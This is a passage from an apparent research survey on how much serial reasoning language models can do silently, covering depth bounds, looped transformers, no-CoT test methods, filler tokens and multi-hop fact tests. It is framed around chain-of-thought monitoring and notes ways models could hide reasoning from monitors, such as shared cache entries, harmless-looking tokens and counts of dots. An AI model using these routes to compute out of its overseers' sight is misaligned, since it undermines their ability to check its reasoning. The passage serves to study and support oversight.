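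Among open models with a written chain of thought, they found none with an NLS depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. Under a standard rule for dividing a training budget, that number grows as the square root of training compute, so depth grows as the eighth root of training compute. Training compute has increased about fivefold a year, which implies that depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 (5^(1/8)) each year and doubles every three to four years.

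The measure fits some models badly. In each of its 61 layers, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a small routine that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. These routines add 12,200 steps in total, but they contain nothing the model has learned and are far too small to do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is a less clear case because its high depth comes from a form of attention that carries a state from token to token. They find this depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from stacked layers.

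NLS depth also doesn't capture a risk that comes from connecting models. A group of deeply recurrent models that exchange internal vectors could do far more unreadable computation than one such model, but most of it would happen in parallel, so the longest path might be only slightly longer. One proposal is to also track the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

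### When researchers disagree about what is readable

DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of 256 tokens at once and then revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes along the current tokens and a vector for each position. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth bound of 608,016 if nobody can read this information, 28.6 times the bound for the ordinary Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If people can read it, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound.

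To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited each vector to information about the tokens the model considered most likely. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% left benchmark scores unchanged, and most of those tokens matched or resembled words in the final text. This is fairly good evidence that the vectors mostly hold guesses about the wording. They concede that it isn't conclusive, since a model could still hide reasoning in tokens that look harmless.

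Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless class DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because the vectors don't meet their conditions. The two teams also disagree about methods that feed back a weighted mixture of tokens instead of a single one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat the mixture as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens, while Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures in its original training. With 1,000 reasoning steps, this choice changes the calculated depth by a factor of 1,000, far more than any detail of the arithmetic does.

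### Running the same layers again

If F stands for the stack of layers that a looped transformer repeats, and h for the vectors at all positions, the model computes

h₀ = Embed(x), h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), …, h_R = F(h_{R−1}),

and chooses the next token from h_R. In the terms of *DeepLoop* (2026), K stored layers that run for R rounds have an unrolled depth of K × R. The second round can't start until the first has finished, so the rounds are serial in the full sense.

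Suppose one model has 120 different layers and another runs the same 60 layers twice, both with a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. The NLS formula gives 10,320 for both, as 120 × 86 for the first and 2 × 60 × 86 for the second. A typical layer has about 12 times the square of the width in weights, or roughly 0.8 billion here, so the first model's layers hold about 97 billion weights and the second's about 48 billion.

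Looping saves only that storage. Both models do about the same arithmetic for each token and need the same amount of memory for the KV cache, which stores the vectors that attention retrieves from earlier tokens. Raschka explains that a layer receives different vectors in the second round, so it needs a separate set of cache entries. Running the 60 layers twice takes about twice as long per token as running them once and needs twice the cache, which is consistent with what *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports.

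Looping also makes it easy to build much deeper models. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications. Another model that Raschka describes has two opening layers, four that repeat and two closing ones. Its developers varied the number of repeats during training, so users can choose to run the middle four layers 8, 32 or 64 times. That gives 36, 132 or 260 layer applications from eight stored layers.

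Models with equal depth can differ in quality. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models to predict text, all with 20 layer applications per token, and varied how many of those were repeats. Running a block of layers r times was equivalent to having about r^0.46 different blocks, so four rounds were equivalent to about 1.9 different blocks. A model with 410 million weights and four rounds predicted text as well as an unlooped one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. In a smaller experiment, *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) found that running three layers twice closed only 35% of the gap between a three-layer model and a six-layer one.

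However, predicting text depends heavily on stored knowledge, and a model with fewer weights can store less of it. Raschka describes a 2025 study in which looping barely changed how much models memorized but improved their performance on multi-step math problems. Sanford and colleagues' letter task needs almost no knowledge, and *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that a small model looped several times solves it very well, using about as many rounds as an unlooped model would need layers. Looped models may therefore lose less ability at serial work than their text prediction suggests.

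The same work proves that one layer, looped L times, can imitate any transformer with L layers. But the single layer must be wide enough to implement every distinct layer, so looping saves little or nothing if all the layers differ.

All these calculations assume that each round reads only cache entries from the same round. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, a September 2026 LessWrong post by the user MBaert, describes what can happen when rounds share entries. Suppose a model runs ten rounds but has cache space for only five, so round 6 overwrites the entries from round 1. When the next token begins round 1, it reads what the previous token computed in round 6. It can then build on that result until its own round 6 and pass it to the following token. Each token extends the chain by five rounds, so depth can grow with the length of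 the text, even if the text is meaningless filler. A company that reports only the number of rounds per token hasn't ruled this out. According to Raschka, the developers of one looped model tried sharing a cache between its two rounds, but that version performed worse and they released the one with separate caches.

### Why depth is not ability

All the figures for real models are upper bounds. Someone may find a shallower circuit for the same network, and theorists can rarely prove that none exists, just as they can't prove that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. Upper bounds are the useful kind for oversight, because they give the most serial computation a model could do between readable points. But if one model's bound is twice another's, this may only mean that someone searched harder for a shallow circuit for the model with the lower bound.

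In a layer of Gemma 3 27B with a depth of 185, about 140 steps go to adding up long lists of numbers, so 11,662 is not a count of reasoning steps.

Depth also doesn't guarantee a useful algorithm. Most settings of a deep network's weights compute nothing useful, yet the depth calculation gives them the same bound as the trained model. Developers can also train a model to do several steps of its written reasoning in a single pass. Sheffield and colleagues note that this leaves NLS depth unchanged, although the model now does more reasoning without writing it out.

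MBaert's mental arithmetic tests suggest that models of similar depth can differ widely in ability. On versions designed to defeat statistical tricks, GPT-6 Astra did roughly three times as well as any other OpenAI model tested, although OpenAI says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

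## Removing the chain of thought and confirming that it is gone

Because depth doesn't determine ability, researchers have to measure ability directly, by giving a model problems and stopping it from writing anything before its answer. This is called the no-CoT condition, and it is hard to set up cleanly because developers train most recent models to reason before they answer, and some interfaces don't show that reasoning to the user.

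### Forcing an immediate answer

Testers usually start by instructing the model not to reason before it answers. The math prompt in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) calls for an immediate answer with "no explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number". A model can ignore this instruction, or it can reason at length where the tester can't see it and then reply with only a number.

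The tester can also write the beginning of the reply, which is called prefilling. Greenblatt starts the replies of Anthropic's models with "Answer:", so that the next token should belong to the answer. Where an interface doesn't allow prefilling, he puts "Answer:" at the end of the question, which is only a stronger hint. Even after a prefill, a model can start reasoning with a phrase like "Let's see". Open models allow a more direct method. Kimi K2.5 normally reasons between two special markers, so *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested it by prefilling both markers with nothing between them. The model then continues as if it had finished reasoning.

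Examples in the prompt show the model what kind of reply to give. Greenblatt includes ten earlier exchanges, each with a problem from the same dataset and only its answer. The examples may also help the model solve the problems, so scores from prompts with different numbers of examples aren't comparable.

Capping the output length limits how much a model can reason when told not to, but it also causes errors. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 53% with no reasoning and only 17% when its reasoning was cut off at half the optimal length. A model that reasons anyway and hits the cap can therefore look much worse than it is.

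Finally, the tester checks whether the model reasoned before answering. Many interfaces report how many reasoning tokens a model used, but the tester has to trust the company's count, and a count of zero doesn't rule out reasoning in the visible reply. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tracked where the answer appeared in each reply to confirm that it came early. They also adjusted their answer-extraction software for each model and dataset so that it worked on nearly every reply. In his multi-hop tests, Greenblatt marked a reply wrong if anything came before the answer, apart from a few fixed phrases such as "the answer is".

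### A model whose reasoning cannot be switched off

Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt accessed the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and prefilled its replies. He gave it 20 worked examples instead of 10, because this made it reason much less often, and capped replies at 20 tokens. He marked any reply that came with reasoning as wrong.

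The remaining risk is that Gemini sometimes reasoned but OpenRouter didn't pass the reasoning on. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. He saw no large change in scores when he raised the cap a lot, although the extra room should have made hidden reasoning more useful.

His other evidence comes from questions too hard to answer without a chain of thought. Gemini did little or no better than chance on four-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, got over 95% of them right when it could reason. If Gemini had used a hidden chain of thought on one question in five, it should have got close to a fifth of the four-hop questions right from that alone. This assumes that it would reason about hard questions at least as often as easy ones, which seems likely.

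The method can also understate Gemini's ability, since the model may perform worse with an unfamiliar format. On a set of arithmetic problems, its score rose from 53.2% to 68.3% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times, but fell to 31.8% when the numbers from 1 to 100 followed the problem instead. In the multi-hop tests, Greenblatt noticed that Gemini returned reasoning much more often with some prompts of this kind. The drop may therefore come from replies he had to reject rather than from worse arithmetic.

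A tester could drop the rejected replies instead of marking them wrong, but this creates the opposite bias. If a model reasons mainly on hard problems, the problems that remain are easier than average. It is best to report both scores and the share of replies rejected.

### Why a short cap is not one forward pass

A model runs one forward pass for each token of its answer, so a cap of 32 tokens permits 32 passes in sequence. In a model with 28 layers, that is up to 896 sequential layer applications, and the tokens can carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. The calculation "12*3=36, 36-8=28, 28/4=7" takes about 20 tokens, depending on the tokenizer, so a model could write out all three steps and stay well under the cap.

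An answer longer than one token also gives the model a few extra forward passes. In an example from Sprague and colleagues, a tokenizer may split 1854 into 185 and 4. The model can then use the 185 when it computes the 4, so it gets a second pass for the last digit. The effect is small for short answers, but the product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits and may need three or more passes. A strict test of a single pass uses answers that fit in one token, or scores only the first token.

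*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, August 2026) used caps to test whether accuracy without a chain of thought falls as problems need more serial steps. The study covered three open models and five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and HumanEval (short Python programs). When a chain of thought was allowed, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens, including their reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without a chain of thought and then with one.

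| Benchmark | No-CoT cap | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32 tokens | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 64 tokens | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 32 tokens | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 32 tokens | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 256 tokens | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

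Without a chain of thought, the largest model solved about 54% of GSM8K problems with up to three calculation steps, 18% of those with four to six, and one of the 14 with seven or more. With a chain of thought, it solved over 91% in every group.

Kurtulush acknowledges that generating m tokens takes m forward passes, and claims only that the caps deny the models a scratchpad. But a model can still write some working in 32 tokens, and more in 64. Kurtulush also argues that the caps didn't just cut off the answers, because the models did well on MMLU and ARC under a 32-token cap. This is weak evidence about the math problems, since an answer on MMLU or ARC is a single letter. A model that starts to work through a word problem may hit the cap before it finishes, especially if the problem is long. Kurtulush has released all the raw outputs, so anyone can check how many contain working.

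The HumanEval results are even weaker evidence about single passes, because a program of up to 256 tokens takes up to 256 passes and each line can build on the lines before it. The benchmark's breakdown by depth also seems to be out of date. An early draft gave Qwen-32B a no-CoT score of 15.9% because the scoring software hadn't removed a marker at the end of the model's replies, which made working programs crash. The corrected score is 62.2%, but the figures by depth still average 15.9%.

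The measures of depth are rough as well. For GSM8K, Kurtulush counts calculation steps, but a problem with six steps may have only three that depend on each other. Accuracy would also fall with more steps if a model did them all in parallel and had some chance of getting each one wrong.

Even so, these small models need to write in order to do math. The gaps of 54 to 68 points are far too large to come from a few cut-off answers, and any working that fit under the caps would have narrowed them. Memorization isn't a good explanation either, because the gaps were 60 to 65 points on a version of GSM8K with new names and numbers. But the study doesn't establish how many steps fit into one pass. Kurtulush also notes that the models had much more computation available when they wrote a chain, and that the design can't separate this from the benefit of writing down intermediate results. A fairer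 comparison would replace the chain with an equal number of meaningless tokens.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Tokens of this kind, called filler tokens, might be dots, the numbers from 1 to 300, or any other text irrelevant to the question. For years they did not seem to help ordinary models. Brauer and colleagues recount that Lanham and colleagues found no benefit in 2023 when they replaced chains of thought with periods, and that Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only with special training on tasks that allow parallel work.

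Greenblatt found that this had changed. He tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. In one condition, the prompt counted upward after the problem, and in another, it repeated the problem several times. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Competition: plain | Count to 300 | 5 copies | Arithmetic: plain | Count to 100 | 10 copies |
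|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

The gain for Opus 4.5 on competition problems is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). The earliest model to benefit measurably was Claude Opus 3, from 2024, so the ability had existed for well over a year before Greenblatt reported it. Repeats worked better than filler for most of the weaker models and about as well for the strongest ones. Too much filler reduced accuracy. Counting to 1,000 lowered GPT-4.1's arithmetic score from 15.8% to 11.0%.

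Greenblatt collected the competition problems himself because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorized the answers to the standard sets. Without a chain of thought, it scored 80 to 90% on MATH and on past papers from two well-known contests, and it did no worse on the hard problems than on the easy ones. On his new set, its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

A reader of Greenblatt's post asked whether the filler merely signaled to the model that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this by telling Opus 4.5 that it would get filler "to give you extra space to process the problem" and then not providing any. It scored 45.8%, almost the same as with the plain prompt. When he provided the filler but called it a distraction, the score was 51.1%, so the improvement came from the tokens rather than from how the prompt described them.

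Brauer and colleagues found larger gains on some tasks. DeepSeek V3, which gained little in Greenblatt's tests, went from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, with a question like "what is 3da − 79?" Starting from 51, the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and 164 in that order, so it may seem odd that meaningless tokens help.

### More work at the same depth

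Filler tokens, like any other addition to a prompt, let a model do more computation in parallel but don't add serial steps. With 300 filler tokens, the model can compute at up to 300 more positions in each layer.

One of Greenblatt's arithmetic problems shows how little of the work is parallel at first sight:

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The // sign means division rounded down. The intermediate results are −805, −27, 1,836 and −1,901, each of which depends on the one before, and the answer is 2,034. Only 77 − (−56) = 133 can be computed in parallel with these steps. But each multiplication consists of smaller products and sums, and a model with more positions can do more of these at once. An operation that takes eight layers when all the work happens in one vector might take five when the work is spread across positions, which leaves more layers for the remaining operations.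 Greenblatt says that filler can't fundamentally overcome the limit set by the number of layers, but it can still help with very serial problems.

Filler can also give a model room to use the doubling methods that shorten chains of lookups. A model that follows more pointers with filler than without it may therefore be using a more parallel method rather than doing more serial computation.

The position of the filler matters because a model can attend only to earlier text. When it processes the first words of a problem, it can't use the rest, so its computation there may be of little use. Filler after the problem adds positions where the model can attend to the whole problem. A second copy of the problem does the same, since the model can attend to all of the first copy while processing each word of the second. This would explain why Brauer and colleagues saw no gain from filler placed before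 the problem.

They also looked inside DeepSeek V3 as it solved the equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order as without it, but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it down. This supports the view that filler spreads the computation of a single pass over more positions and doesn't work like a silent chain of thought.

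None of this conflicts with He and colleagues' Necessity theorem, which limits accuracy with filler to the task's ceiling. That ceiling can be higher than the same model's accuracy without filler. Nobody knows the ceiling for competition math, but if Opus 4.5 gets 45% right with a plain prompt, a rise to 51% with filler only shows that it was below the ceiling before. If filler helped a model of fixed depth multiply ever longer lists of A₅ permutations, that would be evidence against the theorem.

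Filler can, however, add depth if a looped model shares cache entries between rounds, as in MBaert's example. A model may also write the filler itself. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to do this, it did so in 71% of attempts, and on those attempts its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. The model generates each of these tokens in a separate pass, but they can't carry results from one pass to the next if their content is fixed in advance. If the model could choose how many dots to write, the number of dots could carry a result.

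### When filler changes something else

Some gains from filler don't come from extra work on the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 types of filler, including digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals. On four-digit multiplication without worked examples, filler helped Qwen3-235B even when the filler positions were blocked from reading anything before them, so the model couldn't have used those positions to work on the question. The filler may instead have changed how the model divided its attention, or shifted the answer to a more favorable position.

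The best type of filler also depended on the rest of the prompt. For the same model and task, the types that did the most harm when the prompt had no worked examples helped the most when it had five or ten. With ten examples, every type helped the model count variables in code, but none helped with multi-step arithmetic, where it scored very low to begin with.

Repeating the question has a similar problem. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 for the sum of two recalled facts without worked examples, five copies of the question raised its accuracy from 64.7% to 84.7%. With ten worked examples as well as the five copies, it scored 85.7%. The copies seem to have provided much of the benefit that worked examples normally do, though Greenblatt says he doesn't know why. Not all of the 20-point gain should therefore be attributed to extra silent computation.

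Filler can also ruin a test. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication with a plain prompt, but almost zero with filler made of animals, fruits, colors or the NATO alphabet. Baherwani and colleagues found that the model had started producing long outputs instead of short answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports tests of smaller open models using padding tokens, which software normally adds to short inputs to make them the same length. More than 64 of these tokens severely hurt every model except one, which had no padding token of its own and used its end-of-text token instead.

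Testers should still include filler, because a plain prompt may underestimate what a model can do in practice. Greenblatt argues that his scores with filler are more relevant for safety, since a deployed model will usually have plenty of tokens it can use for silent work. But trying many kinds of filler and reporting the best score exaggerates the gain, because the best of 17 noisy results will be partly due to luck. Testers can avoid this by choosing the filler on one set of problems and measuring its effect on another.

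### A checklist for testers

- Turn reasoning off if the interface allows it. Otherwise, prefill an empty reasoning block or the start of the answer, and test whether the model really continues from the prefilled text.
- Give at least ten worked examples with bare answers, and choose problems whose answers fit in one token.
- Reject replies with anything before the answer, and report how many there were.
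- Record the reasoning-token counts, then raise the output cap on a sample of problems. A jump in accuracy suggests hidden reasoning or cut-off answers.
- Include a control task that the model finds easy in writing but can't do silently. A score clearly above chance suggests that it is still reasoning somewhere.
- Compare a plain prompt with repeats and a few lengths of filler, using the same worked examples throughout.
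- Read some of the raw replies, especially when a score is close to zero.

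## Testing with chains of facts

A model that has to answer immediately can get a question about a chain of facts right without following the chain. Suppose a tester asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended steps are to recall that she was born in 1984, and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But a model could also answer "the United States" without working out the year, because Johansson is American or because the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country.

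### Writing a question without shortcuts

A tester starts by asking for each fact separately, because a model that doesn't know Johansson's birth year will fail for a reason unrelated to serial computation. On Greenblatt's multi-hop questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the full chains when it could reason in writing. Missing knowledge therefore explains few of its failures when it couldn't reason in writing. Older models may know fewer of the facts, so a tester has to repeat this check for each model.

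The first and last items also shouldn't appear together in the texts a model learned from. A model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may answer without first identifying John Lennon, because it has read many pages that mention both the song and Yoko Ono. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can only estimate how often two names occur together. Greenblatt mostly avoids this problem by using numbers to connect unrelated subjects. One of his questions is who was Miss America in the year 1900 plus Tupac Shakur's age at death. Few writers have had a reason to mention those two people together.

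Guessing works well when a few answers are much more common than the rest. Greenblatt chose his question types so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He applied the same rule to the intermediate values. If half the chains went through the same US state, for example, a model could assume that state every time and do only the last lookup.

A question's wording can also reveal the bridge entity, as "17th US president" does for Andrew Johnson. Greenblatt left out questions that use the same type of lookup twice, because the two lookups sometimes cancel out. For example, the element whose atomic number is the atomic number of oxygen is oxygen, and a model can answer that without knowing the number.

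These precautions all guard against false successes. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* warns that false failures are just as easy to produce, because the artificial setups that rule out shortcuts can differ greatly from how models normally learn.

### The compositionality gap

In 2022 Press and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. The models often knew both facts but couldn't combine them. The researchers named this failure the compositionality gap, which is

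gap = (both facts right, combined question wrong) / (both facts right).

If a model knows both facts for 200 questions and answers 120 of the combined questions correctly, its gap is 40%.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap on newer models with 18 tasks. Some tasks used facts, such as finding the birth year of a film's director. Others used arithmetic or words, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten example inputs with their answers, followed by a new input. A version of Llama 3 with 3 billion weights had a gap that ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks.

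They also compared models of different sizes on four of the tasks. The gap fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 grew from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and from 74% to 49% as OLMo 2 grew from 1 billion to 32 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and among the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, the gap was no smaller at 405 billion weights than at 70 billion. These results suggest that adding weights alone would not close the gap.

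Part of the gap remains even when a model can reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which answered without a separate reasoning stage. To measure how much of the gap comes from the lack of written reasoning, a tester should therefore give the same model the same questions with and without a chain of thought.

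The gap can also be too small if models get some answers through shortcuts. In 2024 Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES to prevent this, leaving out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training data. They reported latent composability, the share of combined questions that a model answers silently when it knows the separate facts, which is roughly the opposite of the gap. For the best models, this share was 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5% when the bridge was a year.

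This difference makes it hard to describe a model's ability with a single number of hops. A tester who used only countries would have concluded that the best models of 2024 could usually do two hops silently, while one who used only years would have concluded that they almost never could.

### Facts that a model learned separately

Testers can be more certain that a question has no shortcut if they invent the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The researchers made 693 such pairs of facts and wrote 30 versions of each question. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that models could learn to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

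All four models, including GPT-4o, did well when they could write out the steps, but were at chance when they couldn't. A closer check was possible for two of the models. They gave about as much probability to the right answer as to an answer taken from a different question, so they hadn't begun to learn the task.

The order of the layers may explain some of these failures, but it doesn't seem to be the only cause. If a model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it retrieves Hay's name too late to look up the city. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers and this were the only obstacle, about half of the pairs would be in a usable order, and models would answer about half the questions correctly. To force a usable order, the researchers trained the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into later ones. This didn't help,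 and neither did rewarding the network for representing the bridge entity partway through.

Llama 3 did better than chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The result for shared documents is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning, because a model trained on many texts that mention both Russ and Showing can learn to connect them directly.

The strongest positive result came from joining an invented fact to a real one. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, such as that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, and then asked questions such as who created that person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered about 20% of the combined questions, or roughly 30% of those for which it recalled both facts. No text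 had linked the fictional people to the answers, so the model must have used the intermediate fact, such as the language being Scala, at least some of the time.

The researchers were surprised that one real fact made so much difference. They had suspected that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer and to read "Hay" in a question, but represents the name differently in each case. If so, the second lookup can't use the result of the first.

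*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each of whom had one friend and one enemy. The models got 97% of single facts right but answered about 1% of questions like when someone's friend was born correctly. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million weights failed equally.

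For some of the people, the researchers then added text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, without naming the friend. With the best mixture of added texts, models correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group who were left out of the questions in the final stage of training. But they got only about 1% right for people who had never appeared in combined text, although the models had learned 82% of the single facts about those people. Text that always named the friend didn't help unless it came with text that left the name out. No mixture raised three-hop accuracy above about 2%.

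Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can silently combine facts about people only if those people appeared in combined contexts during its first training. This may be too strict, since Llama 3 could do so for fictional people who had appeared only in single facts. The two results are compatible if what matters is whether the training text referred to the bridge indirectly. Ordinary text often refers to Scala this way, but nothing in training had referred indirectly to Hay or to the friends of the excluded people.

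If that is right, a large model trained on much of the internet should do far better than these experiments suggest, because its training data includes most well-known people, places and numbers in many combined contexts. More hops would still take much more data to learn. Yao and colleagues found that the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, and that putting the training examples in a helpful order reduces this amount but doesn't remove the need for extra data.

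### Greenblatt's test on natural facts

Greenblatt built his dataset to test chains of facts that a model has learned from ordinary text. The first fact in each chain is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a famous person's age at death or the number of seats a state has in Congress. The number then identifies the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America title in the year 1900 plus that number. A third hop might be the state's flower or the winner's year of birth. One three-hop question asks for the flower of the state whose position in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

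Some lookups produce another number, such as the day of the month an Oscar winner was born. Greenblatt made four-hop questions by feeding that number into one more lookup.

He tested each model with a plain prompt, with five copies of the question, and with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. The table shows percent accuracy for two of the stronger models.

| Model | Two hops: plain | Two hops: filler | Three hops: plain | Three hops: filler |
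|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions, which is hardly better than guessing. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5, which is newer and better at silent arithmetic, so progress on one type of silent work doesn't guarantee progress on another.

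Gemini's scores on two and three hops are about what we would expect if each join between facts succeeded 60% of the time. A two-hop question has one join and a three-hop question has two, so the expected three-hop score is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured. At that rate, Gemini would score about 22% on four hops, but it scored near chance. This could mean that the model runs out of layers between three and four hops.

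Another possible explanation is that the four-hop questions rely on more obscure facts. They need a number in the middle of the chain, which in this dataset is usually an actor's day of birth or a state's number of counties. Opus 4.5 can recall such facts when it is allowed to write, but they may be harder to recall partway through a chain without writing. The dataset can't separate the effect of a fourth hop from the effect of a more obscure third hop.

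Some models clearly do better on better-known facts. When two-hop questions were limited to such facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, which Greenblatt tentatively attributes to Gemini being unusually good at recalling award winners, whom the easier set leaves out. When he put the lookup tables in the prompt, so the model didn't need to recall facts, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly with repeated questions.

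These results are still a large advance on what researchers had found in 2024. Nearly all of Greenblatt's chains go through a number, and many go through a year, the kind of bridge that the best models mostly failed on in SOCRATES. The two sets contain different questions, so 5% and 60% aren't directly comparable, but the questions alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Openly available models have some of the same ability. Brauer and colleagues asked models for the last letter of the capital of a given place, such as the Indian state of Haryana. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. This test is easier than Greenblatt's because each place has a single, well-known capital. Guessing is also easier, since there are only 26 possible answers and several of those letters rarely end a city's name.

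A reader of Greenblatt's post questioned whether such tests matter for safety, since a model planning sabotage would probably have seen the relevant facts together in training. Greenblatt agreed that those facts would be much more closely related than facts about Tupac Shakur and Miss America. He studied these chains because models were surprisingly bad at them, and he thought the weakness might reflect a more general limit on what models can do in one pass. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* suggests testing oversight directly, by having models attempt harmful tasks while another model monitors their reasoning.

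### Sums and chains

The importance of order is easier to see when two questions use almost the same facts. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle at the end of 2025 to combine facts silently, and he proposed two questions to test this. One asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The other asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

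A model can recall both numbers in the first question at the same time and then add them. The second question has an easier sum, but the model has to finish it before it can look up the element. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got the first question right in all 128 attempts. On the second, Opus 4.5 failed all 128 times, while Gemini succeeded in about 20% of attempts with a plain prompt and 80% with filler.

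Greenblatt wrote a larger set of questions of each type. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy when given the kind of extra tokens that suited it.

| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, five copies of the question | 85.7 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler to 300 | 89.0 | 36.0 |

The only extra knowledge the second column requires is which element has a given atomic number, and Opus 4.5 almost always gets that right when asked it alone. A lookup that depends on the result of a sum therefore lowers accuracy far more than another fact that the model can recall in parallel.

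Chains are also harder than sums because a small error in an intermediate total leads the model to recall the wrong fact. When Gemini had six facts to add, 75% of its answers were within 10 of the correct total, although half the correct totals were 288 or more. It had evidently recalled most of the numbers, and its totals tended to be low, perhaps because it sometimes left one out. In a chain, if the total should be 86 and the model gets 87, it names francium instead of radon. Some failures on chains may thus come from imprecise arithmetic in the middle rather than from a lack of serial steps, a problem that chains with no arithmetic avoid.

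### Four hops with a choice of answers

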